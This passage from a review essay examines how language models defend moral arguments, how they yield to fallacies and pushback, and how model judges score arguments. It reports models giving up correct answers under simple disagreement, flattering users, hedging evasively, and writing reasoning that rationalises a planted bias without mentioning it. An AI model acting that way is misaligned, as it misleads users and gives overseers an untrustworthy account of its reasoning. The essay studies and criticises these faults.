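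Suppose a model's verdict is that Omar should let the passenger ride, because this keeps her treatment going and caring for vulnerable people matters more than a fare. The judge would probably classify this as value-based practical reasoning, which defends a goal by appealing to a value. One of the scheme's critical questions is whether the goal can be reached in other ways. Reworded for this dilemma, it might become "Could the passenger reach the clinic without Omar breaking the company's rule?"

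The model could answer that Omar should help her apply for the pass today, but that she would miss three appointments if she had to wait for it. This answer might get full marks because it uses facts from the dilemma to explain why the obvious alternative is not enough.

The model could also answer that there may be other ways to help her, one of which might be better depending on the circumstances. Nobody would dispute this, and it addresses the question, so it could get 3 for acceptability and 3 for relevance. But if another way might be better, Omar no longer has a clear reason to break the rule, so a judge could give the answer 1 for grounds. The answer still averages 0.67 after conversion, even though the whole defence has failed.

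### Where the defences failed

| Model | Failure rate | Average score | Commitment stability | Same scheme before and after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.90 | not available |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 77.0% |
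| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 0.53 | 62.5% |

Every model failed on relevance less than 0.5% of the time, a marked improvement on GPT-3's opinion piece and on the ChatGPT replies that did not address the article they were supposed to oppose. Staying relevant was also easier in this task, because a specific question establishes what the answer should be about.

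The models failed mainly on adequate grounds and overall sufficiency, and Claude and Llama accounted for 68% of the failures. Claude failed on grounds in 22.5% of cases and on overall sufficiency in 51.1%. Llama failed on grounds in 46.9% and on overall sufficiency in 29.8%. Some of Llama's failures were technical, because it often did not follow the required answer format and the software then treated its whole reply as prior reasoning.

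The failure rate exaggerates the differences between models. Claude failed about thirteen times as often as DeepSeek, but their average scores were the same. Claude's individual answers scored about 0.95 for acceptability and DeepSeek's about 0.77, so Claude tended to make claims that were easy to believe but too weak to support its verdict. GPT-5.4 scored highest for both acceptability and grounds, so a model can do well on both.

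Models that rarely failed still tended to answer the questions only in part. DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini failed on overall sufficiency in at most about 1% of cases, but their average marks for it were between 0.51 and 0.57, which means the judges nearly always gave them the middle mark, for a partial answer. Even GPT-5.4 averaged only 0.61.

The two judges, Claude and GPT-5.4, were also among the models tested. Claude ranked last, so it can hardly have favoured itself, and GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did. GPT-5.4's first place is more suspicious, but the judges disagreed about failing marks in only 0.5% of its defences, so Claude also found hardly any failures there. Across all models, the judges agreed on 89.6% of defences. They disagreed on 29% of Claude's and 30% of Llama's, and people reviewed those cases, so the two highest failure rates depend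 more on human judgement than the others do.

### Hedging

The weak defences contained more hedging than the strong ones. Words such as "might", "could" and "perhaps" appeared 13.4 times per 1,000 words in defences with low marks for grounds and 8.8 times in the rest. Expressions such as "I think" and "unclear" appeared in 34% of defences with low marks for overall sufficiency, compared with 18% of the others. The weak defences were about as long as the strong ones, with a median of 738 words for those with low marks for grounds and 767 for those with high marks.

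These counts are rough because they include "may" when it means permission and "could" when it means ability. Claude and Llama also produced most of the failures, so comparing weak and strong defences partly means comparing these two models' styles with those of the other models. Claude used words like "might" only slightly more often than the other models, 10.6 times per 1,000 words compared with 9.0. That difference seems too small to explain why Claude failed so much more often. The choice of which claims to hedge probably matters more than the number of hedging words.

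The marks for commitment stability support the same conclusion. The judges recorded a contradiction or an abandoned argument in only 2.1% of their scores, but weakening the original position was much more common. Claude received the middle mark, for hedging or weakening its position, 75% of the time and the lowest mark 9.3% of the time. Defences with steadier commitments also tended to get better marks for overall sufficiency, with a correlation of .49, but the same judge gave both marks, so the judge's general impression of a defence may have affected both.

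Henselmans and colleagues interpret most of this hedging as evasion, which Walton and Krabbe describe as the fault of avoiding commitment whenever a difficulty comes up. The models were free to give a conditional verdict from the start, but lost marks when they added conditions only after the critical questions, usually without a retraction. If a model keeps its verdict but no longer stands by its reasons, a critic has nothing definite to challenge.

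Becoming less certain after a good question may simply be honest, since these dilemmas are hard by design. The researchers searched for open concessions, such as "you're right" and "on reflection", and found none in 96.7% of the defences. But a model can revise its view without using one of these phrases, so they conclude that one cannot tell justified qualification from evasion by the wording alone.

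The scoring can't distinguish honest revisions from evasions, because the judges compared each defence with the original text and could mark down any narrowing of the claim. Narrowing can improve an argument. "Omar should let her ride until the pass arrives" needs less support than "Omar should let her ride", and it answers the objection about the pass. By contrast, "another way might be better depending on the circumstances" weakens the verdict without saying what the circumstances are or what Omar should do in them. A future study could separate many honest revisions from evasions by scoring whether a qualification specifies when the verdict would change.

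The effect of a concession also depends on who is questioning the model. Henselmans and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished justification addressed to nobody in particular from justification owed to the people a decision affects. A concession to the passenger or the bus company could be a step towards an agreement, but neither took part in the study's conversations, so there was nobody to accept one.

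Hedging may be related to how well a model argues but not to how well it persuades. It was more common in the badly defended arguments here, but in the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it did not predict whether people followed a persuader's advice. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Reasoning before the verdict and justification after it

All eight models whose reasoning the researchers could score defended the reasoning they wrote while reaching a verdict slightly better than their polished justification. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasoning scored 0.035 higher on acceptability, 0.027 higher on grounds and 0.023 higher on overall sufficiency. Scores for the relevance of individual answers hardly differed, since almost every answer received full marks.

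Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models writing for a reader leave out the trade-offs and possible failures that would help them answer critical questions later. But the experiment also gave the reasoning an advantage. Models could see both their reasoning and their justification when defending the reasoning, but only the justification when defending the justification. For most models, the reasoning was 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification.

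Length is probably not the main explanation. GLM had the greatest difference in length but the smallest advantage in marks for the whole defence, and Claude had a clear advantage even though its reasoning text was shorter than its justification. The researchers could not rule out an effect of seeing both texts. Testing this would require giving models equivalent extra material when they defend their justifications.

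For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was a summary from the developer's system, and earlier research had found that such summaries can misrepresent the original reasoning. Mistral and Llama, which have no separate reasoning channel, were prompted to write out their reasoning. Only DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen provided a full record from a built-in reasoning stage. All four show the same small advantage on individual answers, so the finding doesn't depend on the summaries.

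The models also changed schemes between their reasoning and their justification in at least a fifth of dilemmas, and Llama did so in 42%. Value-based practical reasoning was the most common scheme in both, but its share fell from about 72% in the reasoning to 67% in the justifications. Argument from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%. In the bus dilemma, a model might reach its verdict by reasoning about what people owe a grieving neighbour, then justify it by saying that missed appointments would make her ill.

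Some of these changes may be labelling errors, because Claude alone assigned the labels and many moral arguments mention both values and consequences. But random errors would not double the share of one scheme. Henselmans and colleagues call the shift "rhetorical recoding" and think consequences are easier to defend to readers in a short text. If so, someone who reads only the justifications will overestimate how much a model's stated reasoning depended on consequences.

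### Whether the models only imitate reasoning

Haas and colleagues, who named the facsimile problem, recommend tests designed to expose a model whose moral verdicts come from a different process than the reasoning it displays. Henselmans and colleagues used critical questions for this purpose, assuming that a model that only copies the surface of moral arguments should fail when someone challenges a particular step.

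The models gave relevant and mostly believable answers to questions about their own arguments, and the researchers conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis is false for this set of dilemmas. That seems right if the hypothesis is about shallow copying, in which a model can produce an argument but cannot defend it coherently.

But a model that is better at imitating arguments could pass the test. People have been answering questions such as "is there another way?" and "what about the side effects?" in print for centuries, and their answers follow patterns just as arguments do. A model that has learned to continue moral arguments has probably also learned to continue defences of them. Passing the test therefore doesn't show which process produced the verdict, and the changes of scheme are a reason to doubt that the published justification describes that process. The prior reasoning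 may not describe it either, since Henselmans and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted a bias in the prompt and models wrote reasoning that rationalised the biased answer without mentioning the bias.

A model's defence can still help people decide whether to accept its verdict, because they can examine the reasons without knowing how the model arrived at them. But a good defence is weak evidence of what the model will do next time. Henselmans and colleagues report that in their related study, the same models did not keep their moral verdicts coherent when acting as agents.

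The results also come from a narrow set of 200 dilemmas. None draws on non-Western sources, involves several AI systems, or concerns a real clinical or political decision. All the models with built-in reasoning ran at a low-effort setting, so they might defend their arguments better with more time to reason. Nobody has published the same test on policy arguments like those in the persuasion experiments, which often rest on factual premises that a model can invent.

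### Giving way to bad objections

Critical questions invite a model to supply reasons, but a user may instead insist that the model is wrong, and a good arguer should resist if the objection is bad. *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the summer of 2023 with a benchmark called LOGICOM. GPT-3.5 tried to convince GPT-4 or another copy of itself of 200 claims about controversial subjects, such as whether declawing a cat should be illegal. In some debates, a separate copy of GPT-3.5 rewrote the persuader's messages to include fallacies such as personal attacks, straw men and false information.

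GPT-3.5 ended up agreeing with 37% of the claims when the persuader used fallacies and 29% when it did not. For GPT-4, the figures were 67% and 37%. The paper's summary reports that fallacies convinced the two models 41% and 69% more often, but these averages imply increases of about 28% and 81%. Both models agreed more often when the persuader used fallacies, and the use of a second model to rewrite the messages does not explain this. When the second model gave fair arguments instead, GPT-4 yielded only to the fallacious version on 28% of claims and only to the fair version on fewer than 1%.

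Surprisingly, the more capable model was thus the more susceptible. But much of this agreement may not have involved a change of position. Across all kinds of persuader, GPT-3.5 changed sides in only 16% of the debates where it initially disagreed, and GPT-4 in 20%. False information also differs from the other fallacies, because a model that accepts an invented fact may then reason from it quite well. Since the claims have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether a model that yielded moved towards the truth or away from it.

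Later researchers used factual questions. *Study*, a 2026 press release from the University of Arizona, describes tests of seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm a false statement after it was repeated, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which the release attributes to scarce training data. Prior knowledge may have protected the quiz takers in a similar way.

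Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest to persuade with increasingly argumentative prompts, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret, so the result may have more to do with the scoring than with the model. Marvin Slepian, the senior researcher, said the same faults had persisted over the three years of the study. But none of the seven models is recent by 2026 standards, so the tests can't show whether newer models have the same faults.

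Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected every error when they got a second chance. A model that reverses its answer whenever someone questions it would do the same, so researchers also have to challenge right answers to find out whether a model can recognize its errors.

UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers from 15 models for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at a UN climate conference in November 2026. *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News article reprinted by Global Issues, describes how the researchers began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came at the first sign of disagreement.

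That last figure is the most damaging, because someone who only says "I don't think that is right" has given the model no reason to change a correct answer. New data from an apparent expert might reasonably make a careful person less confident, even if the data later prove false. Changing a correct answer in response to simple disagreement is a common form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. Post-training could well encourage it if the people who rate replies prefer agreeable ones.

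Accounts of the report differ on how many models eventually confirmed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model did, while the UN News article says only some did. Heath also reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed. If that figure and the eight-in-ten figure come from the same test, disagreement alone overturned about a quarter of the right answers.

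The models also had trouble judging evidence when their answers weren't being challenged. The best ones answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions correctly, but only 71% to 77% of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. Argumentation theorists would call this a judgement about relevance. The models in the moral study almost never failed on that condition, but staying relevant to a question is easier than working out whether a particular finding supports or contradicts a claim.

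The climate results seem to conflict with the moral study, in which models weakened their positions but rarely abandoned them. One difference is that a critical question calls for a reason, while a model may treat a user's objection as a request to agree. A model probably also concedes less often when its instructions give it a side to defend. In the earlier experiment on factual claims, models instructed to persuade people almost never conceded when defending a true claim, although those people may have pushed back less than the climate researchers did.

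Henselmans and colleagues want future tests to include people affected by a decision, so that the tests reward justified concessions and penalize sycophantic ones. Such a test would need both sound and bad objections, because a model could do perfectly on the climate challenges by never yielding, or correct every error in the Arizona tests by always yielding, without responding to the quality of the objections.

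## Automated evaluation of arguments

Hinton and Wagemans devoted much of a paper to analysing five arguments. The study that compared models with expert persuaders produced 18,978 conversations, too many for anyone to analyse in that much detail. One possible solution is a model judge, a language model that scores texts in place of a human rater. Researchers have tested models on four tasks an analyst has to perform: rating quality, naming fallacies, raising critical questions and writing out unstated premises.

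### Rating arguments one at a time

In an early test, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, asked GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to rate the 304 debate texts from Wachsmuth and colleagues' study as low, medium or high on all fifteen dimensions of the taxonomy. In one text, the writer argues that television is not better than books because "books has its fixed place in every humans heart". The point is easy to grasp but the grammar is poor, so both "low" and "medium" seem defensible ratings for clarity.

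People often disagreed in such cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and random ratings give about 0. The three experts reached 0.40 and a group of students reached 0.37, so each group disagreed about 60% as much as random raters would. Selection inflated both figures. Wachsmuth and colleagues chose the three experts from a pool of seven for their agreement in a pilot study. When more than three students rated a text, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best.

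The models' alphas ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, but these figures only measure agreement between repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt, so a model that makes the same mistake every time can still have a high alpha. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured "medium" when its prompt contained the experts' definitions, and gave "high" more often when the prompt contained simpler ones. PaLM 2 gave no rating in about 23% of cases, mostly because of its content policies.

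The researchers report moderately high agreement between the models and the experts on most dimensions. On whether the premises were sufficient for the conclusion, however, GPT-3.5's agreement was only 0.15 to 0.29, depending on the prompt, according to slides by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues. PaLM 2's was 0.57 to 0.69. Both models are now old, so this result is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

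### Comparing arguments in pairs

Choosing the better of two arguments is usually easier than scoring each one. In May 2026, Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 models on 13,952 pairs drawn from 1,271 short arguments from a debate website. For each pair, the models picked the better argument in logic, rhetoric or dialectic, or marked a tie. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model to convert these choices into rankings.

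The two speeches about homework would make a good test pair because a competent judge could prefer one for its logic or the other for its rhetoric.

The best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters given three worked examples, agreed with a human rater on 53% of pairs. Always answering "A" would have agreed on 46% to 48%. The model's rankings were more informative than its individual choices because each argument appeared in about 22 pairs on average, so some errors cancelled out. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.48 with the human rankings, compared with 0.12 for always answering "A".

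Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.49, which they call moderate agreement. Kappa corrects for chance, so it should be 0 for a judge who always gives the same answer. They report 0.41 to 0.44 for such a judge, so something is wrong with the calculation. Judging by the percentages, the usual formula would give the best model a kappa of roughly 0.2.

Only one person judged each pair, so the study can't show how often a second person would have agreed. If two people would agree on only 60% of pairs, 53% is a respectable score. The study again shows that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. Mistral-7B gave the same answer in all three runs for every pair, but without worked examples it matched the human choice in only 27% of them, compared with 36% for random guessing.

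### ArgBench and its error analysis

The broadest test, *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, April 2026), combines 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks and evaluates eleven models on them. It scores most tasks with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and mistaken labels, and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, did best. With a few examples in the prompt, it scored 0.66 for recognising an argument's perspective (such as which side it takes), 0.60 for finding arguments in a text, and 0.56 for reasoning tasks (such as spotting fallacies). It scored only 0.48 for assessing the quality of arguments. Larger models also had the smallest advantage over smaller ones on quality, so scale alone may not fix this weakness.

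Some errors had little to do with the arguments. When Mistral-22B was asked to classify one argument as better or worse than another, it answered "better" in 89% of 3,000 cases, and in 93% when given examples. When it was asked to rate single arguments, it chose the middle label 83% of the time.

When Ajjour and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to reason step by step, it reached its output limit without giving an answer on 76% of the questions about argument quality, and they assigned a random label to each of these. It scored 0.43, higher than the 0.39 it got by answering directly. A score of about 0.4 on these tasks is therefore little evidence of skill.

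### Naming fallacies

An automated judge that gives an argument a low mark should be able to identify its flaw. In *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o could identify which rule of pragma-dialectics a fallacy breaks. They took 43 examples from van Eemeren and Grootendorst's work and wrote a close variant of each. For example, "He just says so because he wants to be elected" breaks rule 1 because attacking someone's motives is a way to keep them from being heard. An answer counted as correct only if both the rule and the explanation were right.

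| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 49% | 13% |
| Question and definitions of the ten rules | 12% | 42% | 39% |
| Question and one worked example | 60% | 63% | 86% |

GPT-4o's accuracy tripled when the prompt included definitions from argumentation theory, although Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz conclude that adding the theory does not help. Their conclusion holds for the two older models. GPT-4o's accuracy may have started so low because it lacked the names of the rules it was supposed to give.

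The worked examples helped all three models, but they also made the task much easier. Each example broke the same rule as the sentence the model had to classify, so a model could get the rule right by copying it from the example. GPT-4o's 86% therefore shows that it could apply an explanation to a similar sentence, which is easier than recognising a fallacy unaided.

The researchers then used 167 examples from LOGIC, a collection taken mainly from student quiz websites. Accuracy fell to 23% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and 29% for GPT-4, even though each prompt now contained two examples that violated the relevant rule. The personal attacks in LOGIC were subtler than the textbook ones, which call people morons and crooks.

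Some of the errors probably come from the answer key. It counts "If you love your family, you'll buy this new stealth security system" as a breach of rule 1, but the paper elsewhere classes a similar appeal to parents' concern for their children's safety as a breach of the rule on relevance. A model that chose the relevance rule for the security system sentence would have been marked wrong, even though its answer is arguably correct under the theory.

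All three models date from 2024 or earlier. The ArgBench results are newer but use different labels and scoring. Llama 3.3 scored 0.51 on LOGIC with the collection's original thirteen labels, and 0.87 on detecting personal attacks in an online forum. None of the three models that Ajjour and colleagues examined closely scored above 0.13 on transcripts of political debates, where a model also has to find the fallacious passage.

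The models often missed appeals to emotion. In one test sentence, the speaker argued that there must be objective right and wrong, because otherwise nobody could say whether torturing babies for fun was right. Llama 3.3 classified this as a false dilemma, but the label in the answer key was appeal to emotion. Both labels seem correct, since the speaker allows only two options and uses a horrifying example to rule one out.

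These tests of naming fallacies also leave out the harder task of recognising sound arguments. Every example in Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz's study contained a fallacy, so the test would not expose a model that found fault with every argument, even though such a model would be useless for assessing real debates.

### Raising critical questions

A model could instead raise the questions a reader should ask and let the reader judge the argument. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) proposed this task for language models in *Critical Questions Generation*. In one of their examples, from a 2016 US election debate, Donald Trump argued that Americans were losing their jobs because people were pouring into the country. The critical questions for this argument from cause to effect include how strong the general link is between migration and job losses, and whether something else could be affecting jobs.

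The researchers gave 21 passages from political debates to two open models from 2023, Llama-2 and Zephyr, which produced 495 questions. They first removed irrelevant questions, which introduced new topics, attacked claims the speaker had not made, or would fit any argument, such as "What assumptions is the argument making?" This left 308 questions. For each one that could be linked to an argument in the passage, the researchers then asked, "Can the answer to this question diminish the acceptability of the argument?" Agreement between two annotators on this was 0.65.

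Only 137 questions, or 28%, passed both checks. But the researchers could not link 117 of the relevant questions to any argument that earlier annotators had marked, so they never tested them. Of the 191 they could link, 72% passed. The true success rate was between 28% and 51%, depending on how many of the untested questions were good.

Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt lowered the share of relevant questions from 81% to 71% for Llama-2 and from 68% to 29% for Zephyr, partly because both models began to write questions so general that they fitted any argument. As with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on fallacies, including the theory in the prompt did not ensure that the models could apply it.

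About one in six of the models' valid questions asked what a term meant, for example how the speaker would measure "sufficient surpluses". The theory's standard sets of questions for the schemes contained none of this kind.

A 2025 workshop on argument mining included a competition on the same task. Each system had to produce three useful questions for each of 34 debate passages, meaning ones that could challenge an argument in the passage. Software compared each question with a list of questions that people had already labelled, and gave it the label of the closest match. If nothing on the list was similar enough, a person judged the question.

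The winning team, Favero, Frases and colleagues, describe their system in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025). It used one model to write questions and a second to choose among them. The first model wrote four questions with information about the argument schemes in the passage and four without it, and the second selected the best three. The team's best entry scored 67.6 out of 100. In the team's tests, mixing the two kinds of question worked better than using either kind alone, which suggests that theory helps models more when it guides only some of the questions.

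With small open models as questioner and judge, 59.3% of the questions the judge chose were useful, compared with 55.9% for random selection and 93.5% for a perfect judge. The model judge thus achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement. The questioner had usually written three useful questions, but the judge often failed to pick them. The automatic scoring may account for part of the judge's shortfall, because it gave no verdict on more than a fifth of the questions the judge chose.

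### Writing out hidden premises

Critical questions often target an unstated premise, like the one missing from the BBC page's argument against the death penalty. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (March 2026) describes GAAR, a system that writes out such premises automatically.

1. A model looks for fallacies, then restates the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion.
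2. The model translates the list into formal logic. A program checks whether the premises entail the conclusion and deletes premises that no proof needs.
3. The model translates the result back into English, and a model judge checks it for misreadings, missing premises and unnecessary ones.
4. If the result fails a check, the model tries again.

In the study's tests, all of GAAR's reconstructions were logically valid, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2 working alone at its highest effort. This is less impressive than it sounds because many everyday arguments do not entail their conclusions, and GAAR makes them valid by adding a premise that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true. The muscle argument becomes valid this way too. Its weakness remains, but it is now stated as a premise that someone can reject, which is the main use of a reconstruction.

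A valid reconstruction can also misrepresent what the arguer meant. A model judge compared the two systems' reconstructions for faithfulness and found them about equal, with GPT-5.2 winning 48.8% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

The researchers used GAAR to reconstruct 3,175 arguments. They trained two small Qwen models on the reconstructions and then on each of seven tests of critical thinking. Both models did better on all seven than copies trained only on the tests. The gain was largest in judging legal arguments, where the smaller model's score rose from 47 to 59 and the larger one's from 55 to 63. Training on the argument texts without the reconstructions produced part of the gain on several tests, but much less of it on the legal one.

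The benefit was less reliable for models that had already learned to follow instructions and were not trained on the tests. Of their 14 scores, 11 rose and three fell, including a drop from 65 to 62 on the legal test.

"Critical thinking" has a limited meaning here. Reconstructions of fallacious arguments made the trained models worse, so the researchers left those reconstructions out. They explain that the tests contain few fallacies, so the tests also can't show whether the training helps a model catch fallacies. Two of the three tests of argument quality come from research on which arguments people find convincing or persuasive, so a model that learned to predict persuasion would do well on them even if it had learned nothing about cogency.

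### When human raters disagree

All these scores measure agreement with people, so they are only as good as those people's judgements. In Wachsmuth and colleagues' data, all three experts gave the same overall quality mark to just 44% of the texts. Some disagreement is harmless, because readers can have different tastes in style. Agreement was low, for example, on appropriateness (0.17) and emotional appeal (0.21).

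But it was equally low on global sufficiency (0.17), which covers whether an argument answers foreseeable objections, and only 0.27 on local sufficiency, which covers whether its premises are strong enough. Models failed most often on these two dimensions when they defended their moral verdicts, so human ratings are least dependable on the faults that most need to be detected.

Training the raters and narrowing the question may help. De Wynter and Yuan's professional annotators agreed much more closely, though their task and measure differed. Agreement was also better on the test for critical questions, which covers one possible answer to one argument, than on the broad quality scales.

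Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that adding models to a group of human raters raised the group's agreement, and they recommend using models this way. But agreement could rise simply because repeated runs of a model agree with each other. It would be more useful to check whether the combined ratings predict something outside the group, such as which arguments hold up under a careful critic's questions.

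### Whether model judges reward fluency

Readers can mistake fluent text for sound reasoning, and Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge might likewise give an argument a high mark for logic because of its confident phrasing. They did not test this, and their prompts did not tell the models to ignore style when judging logic. Their best model matched human choices 53% of the time on each of logic, rhetoric and dialectic. The equal rates could arise because both the people and the model judged mostly by general impression, or because the three tasks were equally hard.

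Models may learn the same fault from people's ratings, which developers often use in post-training. Participants in the conspiracy experiments rated the arguments for false theories as stronger. GPT-4 also approved its own comparison with a colleague it had invented, so the comparison's neat form was apparently enough for GPT-4 to approve it.

The study of moral dilemmas, however, provides evidence that model judges don't only reward fluent prose. Its two model judges, one of them Claude itself, often failed Claude's believable answers because their support was weak. A model judge may be less likely to reward fluency alone when it is asked about each condition separately, with the argument's critical questions in the prompt, than when it is asked which text is better.

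Researchers could easily test whether a model judge is scoring cogency or prose style. They could take a sound argument and make two altered copies, one with the same reasons in clumsier prose and one in the same prose with an essential premise removed. A judge that scores cogency should lower its mark only for the second. Without such a test, a high mark from a model judge is weak evidence that the reasoning is good, especially if the text came from a model that writes in the same style as the judge.

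### From evaluation to correction

A good enough automated judge could improve arguments as well as grade them. Hinton and Wagemans suggested filtering a model's output through procedural questions like those in CAPNA, so that failed arguments would not reach the reader. The proposal's success would depend on which questions the software had to answer. A model can check from the text alone whether a conclusion repeats its premise. Deciding whether a premise is true takes outside evidence, and deciding whether the support is sufficient is difficult even for experts.

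The closest thing to a test of such a filter comes from the competition on critical questions, where one team used a judge to pick the best of several drafts. The judge did little better than chance. The team used small models, and a stronger judge would presumably do better. But if the software keeps writing drafts until one passes, the filter will also let through bad arguments that the judge can't recognise.

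A similar technique already works for persuasion, as the reward model in the *Science* experiments showed. The researchers could train that model because they had measured how far tens of thousands of people changed their minds. There is no comparable measurement of cogency, only the opinions of raters who often disagree. This may be the main obstacle to correcting weaknesses in AI arguments, because developers can most easily improve qualities they can measure.

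It takes fewer resources to put critical questions into the prompt and have the model check its own argument. Tests of this have had mixed results. In Musi and Palmieri's pilot study, one such prompt made GPT-4 more cautious about choosing between applicants it had no information about, but another made it choose every time, so the wording evidently matters a great deal.

Musi and other argumentation scholars propose a more ambitious change in *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025). The title plays on "stochastic parrots", a critical name for language models as systems that repeat likely sequences of words without understanding them. A reasonable parrot would be a chatbot that argues with its users to strengthen their critical thinking. They focus on the process of arguing rather than the finished argument, and call for tests of whether users think more critically afterwards.

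*Toward Reasonable Parrots* is a position paper and reports no trial of such a chatbot. One clear advantage of its approach over a filter is that the model doesn't have to reach the right verdict. If the chatbot asks a user how strong the link between migration and job losses is, the user can look for evidence, and a poor question wastes only a little time. Kuhn's interviews suggest that many people need help thinking of objections.

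Limited evidence suggests that questions of this kind can teach people. Calvo Figueras and Agerri describe an earlier chatbot by Musi and colleagues that used critical questions to teach people about fallacies in the news. They report that its users became better at identifying fallacious arguments. That chatbot drew its questions from a prepared database, so the result doesn't show that questions a model writes on the spot would work as well.

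Users would also have to want a chatbot that questions them. When Liao and Sundar let people choose whether to check a health assistant's answer, about half chose not to. The quiz and conspiracy experiments also showed that a persuasive model can argue people out of true beliefs as well as false ones. A fair trial would have users practise with the chatbot and then assess new arguments without it, both sound and unsound. If all the arguments were unsound, a user who had merely learned to object to everything would do well.
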